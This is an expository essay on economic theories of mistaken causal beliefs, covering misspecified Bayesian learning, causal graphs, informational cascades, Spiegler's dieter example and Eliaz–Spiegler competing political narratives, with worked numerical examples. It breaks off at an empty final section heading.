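# Competing causal narratives and learning from wrong models in economic theory

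## Models, causal graphs and learning from other people's choices

In economic theory, a narrative is a causal story that links an action to an outcome, usually through an intermediate step. For example, lower taxes bring investment, and investment brings jobs. The people in these theories fit their stories to true data, so any false beliefs come from the story. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, give the everyday example of a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign for holiday sales that might have come anyway.

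In most earlier research on beliefs, according to Ambuehl and colleagues, economists assumed that people know how their environment works and studied only whether people revise their beliefs by the right amount. In newer work, people can be wrong about which things affect which. This work uses the notation of causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s and the economist Ran Spiegler brought into economics in 2016. A separate line of theory, dating from 1992, covers what people learn by watching one another choose. Readers need a little probability before turning to either.

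### Models, priors and Bayes' rule

A diner has to choose between two restaurants, A and B, and doesn't know which is better. A friend who has tried both recommends A, and this friend's recommendations are right seven times in ten.

Her model is her set of assumptions about how the data she sees come about. Here she assumes that one restaurant is better and that any tip names the better one with probability 0.7, independently of other tips. Her prior is the probability she gives each possibility before the tip arrives, say one half each. The likelihood is the probability of the data under each possibility: a tip for A has probability 0.7 if A is better and 0.3 if B is. Bayes' rule combines the two. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total:

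P(A is better | tip for A) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

A second tip for A, from an equally reliable friend, raises her belief in A to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. If she instead gets one tip for each restaurant, her belief returns to one half. When tips are equally reliable, her belief depends only on how many more tips one restaurant has than the other, and each additional tip in that difference multiplies the odds in its favor by 7/3.

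She can recover from a bad prior. Even if she had started out 99% sure of B, a lead of six tips for A would be enough to change her mind. But Bayes' rule only moves probability among the possibilities that her model allows. It can't give any to a possibility the model leaves out, because zero times any likelihood is zero. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) calls a model misspecified if it excludes the true data-generating process in at least some situations, and correctly specified otherwise. According to *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), the usual guarantee that beliefs converge to the truth no longer holds when the model is misspecified.

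Suppose the two restaurants are equally good, so each tip is like the toss of a fair coin. The diner's model excludes this possibility. A lead of ten tips for A gives her odds of nearly 4,800 to 1 in A's favour, and more than a third of the time, one restaurant will lead by at least ten after a hundred tips. She can therefore calculate correctly and still become almost certain that the leading restaurant is better.

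*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* gives several reasons why someone might hold a model like that, including reliance on rules of thumb, the complexity of the problem, the effort of paying attention and a wish not to read too much into limited data. An intelligent person could hold such a model for any of these reasons.

### Three causal graphs

The diner's model has only one unknown, but a causal story has several variables. It can be drawn as a causal graph, or DAG (directed acyclic graph), in which arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X from outside may change Y even if every other variable is held fixed. When causation is circular, as when income affects spending and spending affects income, the usual fix is to date the variables, so that this year's income affects next year's spending. Most of what follows uses three small graphs.

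In a chain, a cause affects an outcome through a mediator. For example, adverts bring shoppers into the store, and shoppers bring sales (adverts → shoppers → sales). Adverts and sales rise and fall together, but once we know how many shoppers came in, knowing how much the store advertised doesn't improve our forecast of sales.

A common cause is a variable that drives two others. The firm might buy adverts when it sees that the store is already busy (adverts ← shoppers → sales). As before, adverts and sales move together but are independent once we know the number of shoppers.

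So the two graphs imply the same pattern of correlations, although they differ on what adverts do. For example, both fit the following made-up records perfectly. Half of all weeks are busy, the firm advertises in 80% of busy weeks and 20% of quiet ones, and sales are strong in 70% of busy weeks and 30% of quiet ones.

| Chance of strong sales | Adverts → shoppers → sales | Adverts ← shoppers → sales |
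|---|---|---|
| In weeks when the firm happened to advertise | 62% | 62% |
| In weeks when it happened not to | 38% | 38% |
| If it advertises every week, come what may | 62% | 50% |
| If it stops altogether | 38% | 50% |

The top two rows are predictions from observation. Statisticians write them P(y|x), the probability of y given that we see x. The bottom two are predictions of an intervention, P(y|do(x)), the probability of y if somebody sets x. To calculate the second kind, Pearl's method deletes every arrow that points into x, since x no longer responds to its usual causes, and keeps the rest of the graph. Under the common-cause story, that deletion leaves the adverts unconnected to anything else in the graph, so the 24-point gap in the records disappears from the prediction.

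Competing causal narratives can fit the same data. Two managers can agree on every frequency in an accurate spreadsheet and still disagree about whether to cancel a campaign. More weeks of the same records won't settle the disagreement, but an experiment would, and sometimes a natural experiment is available. Ambuehl and colleagues cite the American draft lottery, which the economist Joshua Angrist used in 1990 to estimate the effect of military service. The lottery separated service from its usual causes, such as social background.

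In the remaining graph, the common effect, two variables cause a third. Suppose a university admits anyone with either academic ability or rich parents: ability → admission ← wealth. Half of all applicants have ability, half have rich parents, and the two are unrelated. Among admitted students, two thirds have ability. If we learn that an admitted student has rich parents, the probability that the student has ability falls back to one half, because wealth already explains the admission. Psychologists call this drop "explaining away". If we learn instead that the parents are not rich, the probability rises to one. Ability and wealth are correlated here only because we look at admitted students alone.

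Data can tell this graph apart from the other two. Two unrelated causes that become related once we fix their effect leave a trace that neither a chain nor a common cause would leave. The general rule, which Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1990, is that two graphs imply the same set of correlations exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same places where two unlinked causes meet in one effect. Observation therefore rules out many wrong stories, just not all of them. (Turning a graph into numbers takes a formula that multiplies each variable's probability given its direct causes.)

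People think roughly in this way. In the experiments that Ambuehl and colleagues review, people's judgments usually move in the direction the graph implies, but by less than they should. In one classic test of explaining away, subjects read an essay praising Fidel Castro. When they learned that the writer had been assigned that position, they became much less inclined to think that the writer favoured Castro. People do worse with chains. In a 2014 study by the psychologist Bob Rehder, subjects kept using the original cause to predict the effect even after he told them the value of the variable in between, which should have made the cause irrelevant. One possible defence is that the subjects imagined other routes from cause to effect besides the one described.

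### Learning from what other people choose

So far the diner has learned from what her friends tell her. Now suppose the diners don't talk to each other. They arrive one at a time, each with a private tip, and each sees where the earlier diners went but not their tips.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, opens with such a case, which he credits to an anonymous referee. A hundred people must choose between restaurants A and B, and all start out believing that A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine of them then get tips favoring B. The one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes there. The second diner infers that tip, which cancels out her own, so she relies on the initial 51% and also chooses A. Because she would have chosen A whatever her tip, the third diner learns nothing from her and faces the same problem. All hundred eat at A, although their combined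 tips make it practically certain that B is better. This happens because the second diner's choice, though sensible for her, reveals nothing about her tip. If she had followed her own tip regardless of the first diner's choice, the third diner would have gone to B, and so would the rest.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) reached the same idea independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They define an informational cascade as a situation in which a person who has watched those ahead of her does best to follow them, regardless of her own information.

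In the standard case, restaurants A and B are initially equally likely to be the better one, each diner's private tip is right with probability 0.7, and a diner who is exactly undecided follows her own tip. The first diner follows her tip, so her choice reveals it. The second diner also follows her tip, because it either agrees with the first choice or conflicts with it and leaves her at one half. The third diner can therefore infer both tips from the first two choices. If both diners chose A and her own tip favours B, she has two tips for A and one for B, gives A a probability of 0.7, and enters A. She would also have entered A with a tip for A, so her choice reveals nothing about her tip. Every later diner is in the same position and also enters A.

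If the first two diners split, their tips cancel and the third diner starts afresh. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one restaurant leads by two. In any such pair of diners, both tips are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and they split with probability 0.42. Splits only postpone the outcome, and not for long: the chance of still being outside a cascade after ten diners is 0.42 to the fifth power, or about 1.3%. The chance that the cascade, when it comes, settles on the worse restaurant is

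0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%

The cascade's 15.5% error rate is about half the 30% rate of a diner who relies on her own tip alone, so watching others helps. But it is poor compared with what the diners could achieve by pooling their tips. A simple majority of 21 tips would be wrong only 2.6% of the time, and that error shrinks towards zero with more tips, while the cascade's error stays the same whether twenty people come or twenty thousand.

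The exact figure depends on how people break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues have undecided diners toss a coin, and their formula then gives a wrong cascade about 24.7% of the time. The coin sometimes makes the second diner follow the first against her own tip, and the third diner cannot tell when this has happened. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), points out that, oddly, a second diner who slightly overrates her own judgment helps everyone after her, because she follows her own tip instead of tossing a coin.

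Each of these diners has a correct model of the tips and of the people in front, and applies Bayes' rule to it properly. Their confidence is also well calibrated. After two choices of A, an onlooker with no tip of her own should be 84.5% sure of A, which is how often such a cascade is right. After a thousand more people have gone in, she should still be 84.5% sure, because the thousand were only copying. A diner in the queue also has her own tip and, depending on what it says, should be either 70% or about 93% sure of A.

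Because belief stays at that level, the conformity is fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a single piece of public news can break a very long-running cascade, even if the news is weaker evidence than one person's private tip. They cautiously suggest that Iowa's farmers were in a cascade between 1928 and 1941. The farmers took nine years on average to plant hybrid corn after first hearing of it. Adoption then became widespread, probably because better evidence arrived.

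Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, put a ceiling on how bad things can get for people who reason correctly. Consider all the occasions on which such a person is at least 99% sure of A. She can be wrong on at most one in a hundred of them, or she would have no business being 99% sure. Write π for the prior probability that A is better and q for a level of confidence. Then

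P(belief in A reaches q | B is better) ≤ [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − q) / q]

With even priors and q = 0.99, the right-hand side is 1/99, about 1%. The result covers any number of people and any pattern of who watches whom, including people who learn alone. Correct reasoners can herd on the wrong restaurant fairly often, but they can't often be both wrong and very confident.

Another reason not to make too much of the cascade is that it depends on choices being coarse. A diner can only go to A or B, so others can't tell whether she was torn or certain. If people's actions tracked their beliefs finely, as the size of a bet might, every new tip would affect what they did, and correct reasoners would converge on the truth. Eyster and Rabin point out that even when choices are coarse, watching others never harms a correct reasoner on average.

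This alone cannot make a whole population sure of something false, but that can happen when people use a misspecified model. Their model may be wrong about the world, like that of the diner who never considered that the restaurants might be equally good, or about how much other people know.

If the early diners explained themselves, the later ones would have their tips as well as their choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues grant that communication leads towards the correct outcome when it is credible and costless. But people who explain a choice usually give an account of what causes what rather than raw evidence, and a listener who accepts the account takes on any mistake in it. This raises the questions of which causal accounts people adopt and whether hearing one can be worse than seeing only the choice.

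## How a wrong causal story turns accurate data into a false belief

A listener who accepts someone's causal account still has to put numbers into it, and she can take them all from accurate records. *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2016) gives a precise way to work out what she will then believe. In its model, a decision maker has a causal graph and unlimited data, and she fits the graph to the data.

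### The factorization formula

For any three variables a, x and y, the chain rule of probability gives

P(a, x, y) = P(a) × P(x | a) × P(y | a, x)

This is true whatever causes what. A causal graph shortens it: for each variable, keep its direct causes to the right of the bar and drop everything else. In the graph a → x → y, the only direct cause of y is x, so a drops out of the last term:

P_G(a, x, y) = P(a) × P(x | a) × P(y | x)

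The subscript G marks a belief formed through a graph. The same rule, called the factorization formula, applies with more variables. It multiplies together the probability of each variable given its direct causes.

Someone who fits a graph to data therefore uses the graph to decide which conditional probabilities she needs, takes each one from the true data and multiplies them. If y is unrelated to a once we know x, the two formulas agree and her belief is true. Otherwise her belief is false, even though each of the three probabilities she multiplied is correct.

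### Dieter's Dilemma

Spiegler's best-known example concerns a dietary supplement that has no effect on anyone's health. In his lecture slides, *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017), the supplement changes the level of a chemical in the blood. The version below uses a symptom instead of the chemical, with illustrative figures in the spirit of the paper.

Half of all people have a disease, whether or not they take the supplement. A sick person shows a symptom unless she takes the supplement, which hides it. Let a = 1 if a person takes the supplement, x = 1 if she has the symptom and y = 1 if she has the disease. Then x = y(1 − a), and the true graph is supplement → symptom ← disease, with the symptom as a common effect. The dieter believes the graph is supplement → symptom → disease. She thinks the symptom causes the disease, a mistake known as reverse causality.

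Suppose she has records of 600 people, half of whom take the supplement. She looks up what her graph requires:

- None of the takers has the symptom, and half of the abstainers do.
- Everyone with the symptom is sick.
- Of the 450 people without the symptom, 150 are sick, which is one third.

All of that is correct. She then reasons that if she takes the supplement, she won't have the symptom, so her risk of disease is 1/3. If she doesn't take it, she has a 1/2 chance of the symptom, so her risk is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/3 = 2/3. The true risk is 1/2 either way. Here is the actual distribution of the 600 people and the one her fitted graph implies.

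| Group | True number | Number she believes in |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it, no symptom, sick | 150 | 100 |
| Takes it, no symptom, healthy | 150 | 200 |
| Abstains, symptom, sick | 150 | 150 |
| Abstains, no symptom, sick | 0 | 50 |
| Abstains, no symptom, healthy | 150 | 100 |

One third of all symptom-free people are sick, but the share is half among takers and zero among abstainers. Her mistake is to apply the one-third average to both groups. This in effect moves 50 sick people from the takers to the abstainers, so she believes there are 50 sick abstainers without the symptom when in fact there are none.

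The size of her mistake depends on how many people take the supplement. Call that share α. Among symptom-free people, the fraction who are sick is (α/2) / ((1 + α)/2) = α/(1 + α), so the fall in risk that she credits to the supplement is

½ × [1 − α/(1 + α)] = 1 / (2(1 + α))

The true fall is zero for every α.

### Personal equilibrium

Suppose the disease lowers a person's payoff by 1 and taking the supplement lowers it by 1/3. When hardly anyone takes the supplement, almost everybody without the symptom is healthy, and the supplement seems to cut the risk of disease by nearly 1/2. That is more than 1/3, so more people take it. As they do, the symptom-free group includes more sick people who take the supplement, and lacking the symptom becomes a weaker sign of health. If nearly everyone took the supplement, the perceived benefit would fall to about 1/4 and people would stop taking it. When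 half of people take it (α = 1/2), the perceived benefit is exactly 1/3 and nobody has a reason to change.

Spiegler calls this kind of state a personal equilibrium. People choose only actions that look best to them, given the beliefs they form by fitting their graph to long-run data, which include their own choices. (If nobody ever abstained, there would be no data on abstainers, so the definition lets a vanishingly small share of people choose by mistake.) This concept isn't needed for someone with the correct graph, because the supplement's effect on her health doesn't depend on how many others take it.

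At a cost of k between 1/4 and 1/2, the share of people who take the supplement settles at (1 − 2k)/2k. Multiplying that share by k gives the average amount wasted per person, (1 − 2k)/2, which rises as the supplement gets cheaper. Cutting the price from 0.4 to 0.3 doubles the average waste from 0.1 to 0.2.

The same arithmetic applies to a government that reverses cause and effect between debt and growth. Spiegler (2014), in the working version of *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, supposes that growth is high half the time whatever the government does, and that debt is high only when the government spends freely and growth is low. The government values both spending and growth, and since spending doesn't affect growth, it should always spend. But it believes that debt holds growth back. It correctly sees that austerity lowers debt and that high debt and low growth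 go together, so it expects austerity to bring growth. If it values high growth at more than twice the benefit of spending, it can't keep spending all the time. At four times or more, permanent austerity is an equilibrium.

A mistaken causal belief can also become harmless when people act on it. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (Spiegler, 2021) considers people who forecast inflation after seeing how fast the money supply is growing. In the model, inflation equals money growth plus noise, and employment responds to inflation, but the forecasters believe employment is an independent cause of inflation.

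Suppose first that employment responds to all inflation, expected or not. Employment then rises with money growth, and the forecasters attribute part of money growth's effect on inflation to employment. Since they also think employment is unrelated to money growth, they leave that part out when they forecast inflation from money growth. With equal noise in inflation and employment, their forecast responds to money growth only half as much as it should.

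Now suppose that employment responds only to unexpected inflation. If the forecasts are right, money growth has no effect on employment, so the forecasters' false assumption fits the data and their wrong graph still produces correct forecasts. Spiegler concludes that reverse causality can do less harm to the people who act on it than to an outsider studying them. The dieter's purchases, by contrast, reduce her mistake but never remove it.

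### Wrong graphs that do no harm

Adding unnecessary arrows to a true causal graph never distorts a belief. Each extra arrow only adds a variable to condition on, and conditioning on an irrelevant variable leaves the probabilities in the data unchanged.

Reversing arrows can also be harmless. Statisticians call two graphs Markov equivalent if they imply the same correlations, as the chain and the common cause did for adverts and sales. A person whose wrong graph is Markov equivalent to the true one gets every frequency right, though she may still decide badly, like a manager who pays for a useless campaign. Right frequencies are enough for a right decision when the action has no causes in the true graph. The dieter's action has none, but her graph isn't equivalent to the true one, because the true graph has two unlinked causes pointing to the same effect and hers doesn't.

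A graph can be wrong in one part and still give true beliefs about the variables that matter. An ancestral clique is a group of variables in which arrows join every pair and no arrow comes in from outside. Within such a group, the factorization formula leaves out no conditioning variables, so it coincides with the chain rule and the person's belief about the group is true, however wrong the rest of her graph is. The same holds if the group is an ancestral clique in at least one Markov equivalent graph. In the dieter's chain, supplement and symptom form an ancestral clique. Reversing the whole chain gives an equivalent graph in which symptom and disease form one, so she is right about both pairs. She is wrong only about supplement and disease, the pair her decision depends on.

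Perfect graphs give a weaker guarantee. A graph is perfect if, whenever two variables directly cause a third, an arrow also joins those two. Every chain is perfect, since no variable in it has two direct causes. The university graph, ability → admission ← wealth, isn't perfect because no arrow joins ability and wealth. Suppose that 40% of applicants have both ability and rich parents, 40% have neither, 10% have only ability, and 10% have only rich parents. A university that takes anyone with either will admit 60%. Someone who fits the graph to these data treats ability and wealth as unrelated, so she thinks only a quarter of applicants have neither and expects 75% to get in.

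This can't happen with a perfect graph. Spiegler proves in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* that a person's estimates of each variable are right on average, whatever the true distribution, if and only if her graph is perfect. The dieter's table is an example, since both columns contain 300 sick people. Others may exploit an imperfect graph. In Spiegler's example, the public thinks output is unrelated to monetary policy, so the central bank can keep inflation above what the public expects, year after year.

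Perfect graphs, which keep every average right, are also the only graphs in which no amount of passive observation can settle the direction of any arrow.

### How large can a false correlation be?

The dieter could watch the overall rate of disease forever and see nothing wrong. In *Cheating with Models*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2020) ask how much an analyst could mislead an audience that checks only overall figures like this one. The analyst wants to show that two variables are strongly correlated. He doesn't alter the data, but he chooses which other variables to include in his model and how to connect them. The audience checks that the fitted model gives each variable its true average and spread, but doesn't check correlations.

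In one of their examples, a drug company wants to link the dose of a new drug to ten-year survival. Nobody has ten years of data yet, but the company can measure how the dose affects a blood marker, and past records show how that marker relates to survival. The company fits the model dose → marker → survival, choosing from many possible markers.

If we measure each variable in standard deviations, one extra unit of dose predicts ρ₁₂ extra units of the marker, where ρ₁₂ is the correlation between the two. One extra unit of the marker predicts ρ₂₃ extra units of survival. The chain therefore implies a correlation of ρ₁₂ × ρ₂₃ between dose and survival. (The dieter's numbers work this way as well: −0.58 × 0.58 gives her a correlation of about −1/3 between supplement and disease.)

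Suppose that dose and survival are in truth uncorrelated. To see how large the product can get, picture each variable as a vector of length 1, with the correlation between two variables equal to the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Variables that move together perfectly lie at 0°, uncorrelated ones at 90°, and exact opposites at 180°. Dose and survival are then at right angles. Put the marker between them, at an angle θ from dose and 90° − θ from survival. The product is

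cos θ × cos(90° − θ) = ½ sin 2θ

The product of the marker's correlations with dose and survival is largest when the marker is an equal mixture of the two, at θ = 45°. Its correlation with each is then about 0.71, so the product is 0.5. Tilting the marker out of the plane of dose and survival would only lower these correlations, because part of its length would lie in a direction that correlates with neither.

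Longer chains do better. Take any variable in the middle of a chain and hold its two neighbors fixed, with an angle γ between them. If it lies at an angle α from the first, its contribution to the product is

cos α × cos(γ − α) = ½ [cos γ + cos(2α − γ)]

which is largest when α = γ/2. Every variable should therefore sit halfway between its neighbors, so the best chain divides the whole angle into equal steps. If the true correlation is r, the whole angle is arccos r, and n variables make n − 1 steps. The largest correlation the analyst can suggest is

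[cos(arccos r / (n − 1))]^(n − 1)

| Variables in the chain | Largest suggested correlation when the truth is 0 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 11 | 0.88 |

As the chain gets longer, the largest correlation it can suggest approaches 1. The cosine of a small angle of t radians is about 1 − t²/2, so doubling the number of steps, which halves each angle, cuts each cosine's shortfall from 1 to about a quarter and roughly halves the total shortfall. Even when the true correlation is −0.5, a chain of eleven variables can suggest a correlation of 0.80.

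More complicated graphs don't help the analyst. Eliaz and colleagues prove that for almost all normally distributed data, only perfect graphs pass the audience's check, and that the analyst can replace any perfect graph with a chain that does at least as well. Taking the choice of graph away from him doesn't help the audience, because a standard algorithm that searches for the best simple graph will produce the same chain from the variables he chose.

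This is a worst case, and reaching it requires variables that are related in just the right way. With yes-or-no variables that each split the data in half, a chain of any length can turn a true correlation of zero into at most 0.37. Still, real data can come close to the limit for three variables. In World Health Organization figures for 2009, the correlation across countries between urban population and deaths from liver cancer was 0.05. When Eliaz and colleagues added coal consumption as the link between them, they got 0.43. The resulting story, that cities burn coal and coal causes cancer, sounds plausible. *Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss 2019), the earlier version of their paper, adds that an analyst with only ten candidate variables gets a modest result, while one with hundreds gets close to 0.5. So it matters a good deal how many variables an analyst tried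 before choosing one.

### Why not simply compare outcomes?

An obvious objection is that the dieter could use her 600 records to compare how many people got sick with and without the supplement. She would find 150 out of 300 in each group and wouldn't buy it. In the theory's terms, she would be using the graph supplement → disease, which gives her the correct belief.

Spiegler assumes that the dieter doesn't make this comparison, for several reasons. One is that people can't take in a whole joint distribution, so they learn a few correlations and use their causal model to choose which ones. A dieter who is sure that the supplement works through the symptom looks up how the supplement affects the symptom and how the symptom affects health, which Spiegler describes as asking the wrong questions.

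He also describes a case in which the dieter can't make the comparison, because each row of her spreadsheet records the symptom and either the supplement or the disease, but never both. She fills in each missing disease entry by copying one at random from the rows with the same symptom, and fills in the missing supplement entries the same way. The completed spreadsheet has exactly the frequencies P(a) × P(x | a) × P(y | x), so she reaches the belief that goes with the chain without any causal conviction. If she then compares outcomes by action in the completed spreadsheet, she finds the same 1/3 and 2/3 as before.

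The second defense is better, though it covers fewer cases. It applies to the drug company, whose patients won't reach ten years for a long time, and to anyone who gets her facts from separate sources. It helps little with a dieter who can ask twenty friends what they take and how they are. In her case, the theory has to assume that she doesn't think to ask or doesn't think asking is worth the trouble. *Rational Misspecification* (Eilat and Eliaz, 2024) examines whether asking seems worth the trouble, and proposes a way to set an upper limit on what a person with a wrong model would expect to gain from a more accurate one.

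Comparing outcomes directly can also mislead. It works for the dieter because nothing affects both her action and her health. Suppose instead that masks do nothing against a virus, and that older people are more likely both to wear them and to fall ill. A raw comparison will make masks look harmful, while comparing people of the same age corrects the error. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (Spiegler, 2023) studies people who make comparisons but differ in which variables they hold fixed.

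Personal equilibrium sometimes corrects the error of people who compare mask-wearers with non-wearers without accounting for age. Suppose everyone finds masks equally tiresome and would wear one only if it worked. For mask-wearing to vary with age, some people must take age into account when they decide. In Spiegler's model, those people also have the data on age, so they compare people of the same age, find that masks do nothing and stop wearing them. Mask-wearing then no longer varies with age, and even the people who make the raw comparison get the right answer. This correction depends on being able to rank people, roughly, by how many variables they hold fixed. When some people hold one variable fixed and others hold a different one, Spiegler shows that the worst case can be as bad as it would be without the equilibrium requirement.

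## Choosing the story that promises most

The dieter knows only one causal story. In politics, people usually hear several, each supported by accurate statistics, and have to choose among them. Eliaz and Spiegler (2020), in *A Model of Competing Narratives*, assume that people choose the most hopeful one. In their model, people rank stories by the anticipatory utility they get from believing them, which is economists' term for the pleasure of expecting a good outcome. In other theories, people choose the story that best fits the past. Much of what follows comes from the paper's working version, which has the same title (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018).

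### Pairs of stories and policies

In the model, a story always comes with a policy. For example, a government can be hawkish or dovish towards a hostile country whose regime the public wants to fall. A policy d is the share of the time that the government is hawkish. The policy actually has no effect on the regime, which falls with probability μ either way. The public also has an ideal policy d*, for reasons unrelated to the regime, and C(d − d*) measures how much it dislikes a departure from that ideal. This dislike is zero at the ideal, negligible close to it, and grows faster the further the policy moves away.

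Someone who believes a story s fits its graph to the record and gets a probability of regime change under each action. If the government follows policy d, she expects regime change with probability

V(s, d) = d × P_s(change | hawkish) + (1 − d) × P_s(change | dovish)

Her net anticipatory utility from the pair is

U(s, d) = V(s, d) − C(d − d*)

Someone who believes the true story expects μ whatever the policy, so she prefers d* and her U is μ. Everyone in the model has the same tastes and the same records, so if they support different policies, they must believe different stories.

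Their beliefs also depend on α, the share of the time that the government has been hawkish, because the correlations in the record change with α, just as the dieter's correlations changed with the number of people taking the supplement. An equilibrium is a value of α together with a set of narrative-policy pairs, each of which prevails some share of the time. Given α, no available pair can offer a higher U than the pairs that prevail. The prevailing policies, weighted by how often each prevails, must average to α.

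Eliaz and Spiegler prove that an equilibrium always exists. They prefer to interpret the shares as describing swings over time, in which one pair dominates public opinion for a while and then gives way to another, though the shares could also be the sizes of two political camps.

### Hawks and doves

In the working paper's main example, μ and d* are both 1/2 and the cost is k(d − ½)². The record also includes nationalist feeling in the hostile country, which is strong when policy is hawkish and the regime survives, and weak otherwise. Suppose the record covers 1,000 months, 586 of them hawkish.

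| Policy | Regime falls, nationalism weak | Regime survives, nationalism weak | Regime survives, nationalism strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | 293 | 0 | 293 |
| Dovish | 207 | 207 | 0 |

The doves' story is the chain policy → nationalism → regime. Eliaz and Spiegler call this a lever narrative, because it treats nationalism as a lever that policy can pull. Nationalism was weak in every dovish month and in half of the hawkish ones. The regime fell in 500 of the 707 months of weak nationalism, or 71%, and never fell when nationalism was strong. The doves conclude that a dovish policy gives a 71% chance of regime change and a hawkish policy half that, about 35%.

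The hawks' story uses the same three variables but has policy → regime ← nationalism. Nationalism now comes and goes for its own reasons, and a spell of weak nationalism is an opportunity to topple the regime, so Eliaz and Spiegler call this an opportunity narrative. Nationalism was weak in 71% of all months. In those months the regime always fell if policy was hawkish, and fell half the time if it was dovish. The hawks conclude that a hawkish policy gives a 71% chance of regime change and a dovish one about 35%. (They also need the regime's chances under a dovish policy and strong nationalism. That combination almost never occurs, and the paper's figures assume that the regime then survives.)

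The true chance is 50% under either policy. The doves make the same mistake as the dieter, applying one average to all months of weak nationalism. The hawks use the overall frequency of weak nationalism, 71%, when the frequency is 50% in hawkish months and 100% in others.

Each camp thinks that its favored action improves the chance of regime change by √2/4, or about 35 percentage points. It will move away from the ideal until the extra cost of another step, 2k times the distance already travelled, equals this gain. The distance is therefore √2/(8k), and the two policies are

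dovish: 1/2 − √2/(8k)  hawkish: 1/2 + √2/(8k)

With k = 1 these are about 0.32 and 0.68. A believer in either story expects regime change with probability 0.593. Subtracting 0.031 for the departure from the ideal gives her an expected payoff of 0.562, compared with 0.50 under the true story. Her actual payoff is 0.469, because the departure lowers it by 0.031 without making regime change more likely.

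### Why neither story wins

The next table shows why the more attractive of two false stories doesn't drive out the other. It gives what each camp expects from its own action, and the camp's net anticipatory utility when k = 1, for different histories.

| Share of past months that were hawkish | Hawks: chance of change if hawkish | Doves: chance of change if dovish | Hawks' U | Doves' U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
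| 30% | 85% | 59% | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 58.6% | 71% | 71% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 60% | 83% | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Nationalism can be strong only in hawkish months. As these months become more common, weak nationalism becomes rarer, and the hawks see fewer opportunities. Weak nationalism also becomes a better sign that the regime is falling, because fewer of the months with weak nationalism are dovish months in which the regime survived, and this helps the doves. So as a policy becomes more common, the story that supports it misleads people less, and the other story gains.

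The two stories are equally attractive when the hawks' figure for a hawkish policy, (2 − α)/2, equals the doves' figure for a dovish one, 1/(2 − α). This gives (2 − α)² = 2, so α = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. With k = 1, the hawkish pair must prevail about 74% of the time for policy to average this value.

The working paper states this result for every k above √2/4 (about 0.35), a condition that keeps both policies between 0 and 1. But the result also requires k to be no more than about 2.06. Above that, both policies are so close to 1/2 that no mixture of them can average 0.586, and the hawkish pair prevails alone.

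### Stories that are right about the present

A sceptical citizen could easily detect the hawks' advantage, because their story is wrong even about the policies already in force. Applied to the actual mix of hawkish and dovish months, it implies that the regime falls 56% of the time, but the recorded rate is 50%. The doves' story correctly implies 50% and overstates only what would happen if policy became more dovish than it has been.

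Eliaz and Spiegler therefore consider a public that rejects any story with a wrong average outcome for current policy. They call this requirement "no status-quo distortion." Spiegler's theorem about average estimates implies that every perfect graph satisfies it, while imperfect graphs generally violate it. The doves' chain is perfect, but the hawks' graph is imperfect because it has two unlinked causes of the regime's fate.

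Without the hawks' story and with k = 1, the doves' story prevails half the time, paired with a policy of about 0.34, and the true story prevails the other half, paired with the ideal policy. The average share of hawkish months falls to 0.42, which weakens the doves' story until it offers exactly 0.50 after costs, the same as the true story.

This result is one-sided because the stories can use only one extra variable. In their main theorem, Eliaz and Spiegler allow many, and assume that every variable that makes hawkishness look useful has a mirror image that does the same for dovishness. If every available graph is perfect, any equilibrium has exactly two policies, one on each side of the public's ideal.

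This is because the graph of V against d is a straight line for each of these stories. Since every story is right about current policy, all the lines pass through the same point, where d = α and V = μ. Changing the story can therefore raise V on one side of that point only by lowering it on the other.

If a single policy prevailed all the time, it would have to equal α, so nobody could expect more than μ from it. If it differed from the ideal, the true story with the ideal policy would offer more. If it was the ideal, a false story with a slightly different policy would offer more, because hope grows in proportion to the distance from α, while a small departure costs almost nothing. So there must be a policy on each side of α. There is only one on each side because costs rise ever more steeply, which leaves a single best distance in each direction. The two policies must also be on opposite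 sides of the ideal. If both were above it, for instance, the doves could raise their hopes and lower their costs by becoming more dovish.

The proof uses causal graphs only to guarantee that stories are right about the present. Any other way of distorting beliefs that met the same conditions would also produce two camps. Both pairs give the same U, so the theorem cannot explain why someone joins one camp rather than the other.

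When each story can use only one intermediate variable, the best choice is one that takes a particular value whenever the favored action or the good outcome occurs. The dieter's symptom fits, because people don't have it if they take the supplement or if they are healthy. If the outcome is good half the time and the ideal policy is 1/2, each camp believes that its own action succeeds two thirds of the time and the other camp's one third, the same figures as in the dieter example.

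Eliaz and Spiegler give the example of American trade policy. Protectionists would point to imports from China, which are low both when trade barriers are high and when manufacturing employment is high. Free traders would point to a variable such as industrial exports. Changes in technology, rather than trade, might explain why either imports or exports are correlated with employment.

A public that doesn't check stories against current policy does worse. If departing from the ideal also carries only a small penalty, opportunity narratives prevail and policies come close to the two extremes. Oddly, when hawks do best by presenting a variable as a link in a causal chain, doves do best by presenting the same variable as an outside circumstance.

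### What each camp could learn from the other

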